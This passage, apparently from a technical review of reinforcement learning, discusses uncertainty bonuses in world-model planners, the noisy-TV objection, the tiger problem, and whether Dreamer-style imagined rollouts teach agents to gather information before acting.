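| At least 95 per cent | 10 of 22 | 21 of 22 | 19 of 22 |
| All episodes | 13 of 39 | 29 of 39 | 31 of 39 |

Most of the gain over LeWorldModel comes without the bonus. The bonus seems to help when the goal is hidden and may hurt slightly when it is in view, but six episodes are very few. The size of the effect is also hard to explain from the formula. Averaging a squared distance over samples already adds their variance to the cost, as in Huang's formula for quadratic costs. In the kitchen, $\beta$ was 0.1, so the bonus as written cancels only a small part of that penalty, and the planner should still prefer plans with less spread. Either the code scales the two terms differently or the small sample exaggerates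 the effect.

A more basic objection is that the samples may differ because of noise that no observation will remove. A planner that rewards spread would keep watching a television that shows static. Feng and colleagues connect $U$ to information by treating the random input of the flow model as the unknown fact about the world. Given that input, the prediction is fixed, so on this account all of the spread is information, even when it comes from noise such as the outcome of a coin flip.

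In the tiger problem, the next sound can be hard to predict even when it would provide little information about where the tiger is. The entropy of the next sound is 0.693 nats when the agent's belief is 0.50 and 0.458 nats when it is 0.97. At both beliefs, 0.423 nats come from sensor noise, which remains even if the agent knows where the tiger is. Subtracting the noise leaves the expected information about the tiger's location, which falls from 0.270 to 0.035 nats. A bonus based on entropy alone would fall by only a third and would never reach zero.

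The best defence of EpicWorldModel is that its test scenes hardly change on their own. If the fridge has one fixed place and the camera is accurate, looking removes the spread, so spread and information are nearly the same. Feng and colleagues use $U$ as a practical bonus and do not claim that it estimates entropy.

Nuijten and de Vries answer the objection more generally by subtracting the entropy of the noise from the entropy of the predicted next state, which leaves exactly the information about the weights. Only this information depends on the plan, because their model has the same noise everywhere. It depends on where the agent has been, not on how well it predicted, so it shrinks even when the agent watches a television showing unpredictable images. This protection comes from the model's fixed features and constant noise, and they did not test the agent in a world with such a distraction.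 Belief search avoids the problem if its model is right, because an observation has value only if it improves a later action.

### Whether imagined rollouts teach an agent to look

Dreamer trains a policy on imagined rollouts, without tree search or a bonus for reducing its uncertainty. In *Dream to Control*, these rollouts start from states inferred from recorded experience. The policy chooses each action based on the imagined latent state, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes. That state contains a random sample $z$ instead of a belief.

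A policy that reads a sampled latent $z$ could repeat QMDP's mistake. If $z$ encodes which side the tiger is on, each draw puts the tiger behind a definite door, so the policy could open the other door at once and listening would be pointless. Waiting would work as well as listening, because the next draw would also specify a side.

But the draw cannot contain information that the agent lacks, because the posterior depends only on the memory and the current observation. *Dreaming* (2020), a variant of Dreamer without image reconstruction, keeps this design. At a belief of 0.50, the posterior may draw "left", but the draw is independent of the tiger's real position, so in the recordings the tiger is then on the right half the time. The prior learns from these recordings, so in imagination too, a policy that trusts the draw meets the tiger half the time and learns not to trust it. If the prior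 matched the posterior perfectly, imagined sequences of latent states would have the same distribution as those the filter produces from real observations, and a policy could exploit nothing in imagination that it would lack in reality.

*Informed POMDP* (2023) formulates the procedure so that, at each imagined step, the prior draws a latent in place of an encoded observation, and the same function that processes real observations adds this latent to a summary of the history. An imagined listen therefore adds an imagined sound to the summary on which the policy acts. Later sounds tend to match it, and opening a door after two matching sounds is rewarded as it would be in reality. Training on the imagined reward can therefore favour listening without any bonus.

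The argument depends on conditions that training may not meet. The prior has to learn that a second sound tends to repeat the first. DreamerV3's floor on the KL loss can prevent this when little else in the scene is unpredictable, because predicting a sound at even odds gives a KL of only 0.69 nats, which is below the floor. The model would then imagine each sound as an independent coin flip. Reaching a lead of two would take four sounds on average instead of 2.7, and the plan would seem to be worth +2.7 instead of +4.0. The recordings must also include episodes in which the agent listened and then opened a door, or the model cannot learn what the sounds mean.

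Smoothing, which Becker and Neumann recommend, would remove the protection, because a smoothed sample reflects observations that the agent had not yet received. Such samples would tend to match the tiger's true position, so a policy trained on them would learn to rely on information it will not have. A designer who wants smoothing should give the policy the filtered belief instead of a sample.

A small navigation problem from Hoerger and colleagues tests whether an agent reduces its uncertainty before acting, although they designed it for another purpose. A robot starts on one of two floors without being told which, and it senses only its distance from the walls. Each floor has its own goal. Reaching the correct goal gives a reward of 100, and reaching the wrong one gives a penalty of 100. If the floors are equally likely, a robot that goes straight to a guessed goal cannot average more than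 50, because the penalty for a wrong guess is at least as large as any reward it later gets from the correct goal. DreamerV3 reached the correct goal in all 100 trials and averaged 60.7, about the same as VOiLA's 60.3. Because its average exceeded 50, it must usually have identified its floor before choosing a goal.

This shows that a policy trained in imagination can wait for information before it commits. It is weaker evidence that such a policy will give up reward to get information, because the robot may pass an informative wall on its way to either goal. A stricter test would be the tiger problem with an added waiting action that gives zero reward. An agent that treats its sampled latent state as the true state would lose heavily, and one that expects to learn the tiger's location without listening would wait and earn 0. Only an agent that has learned to listen to locate the tiger would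 earn about +5.
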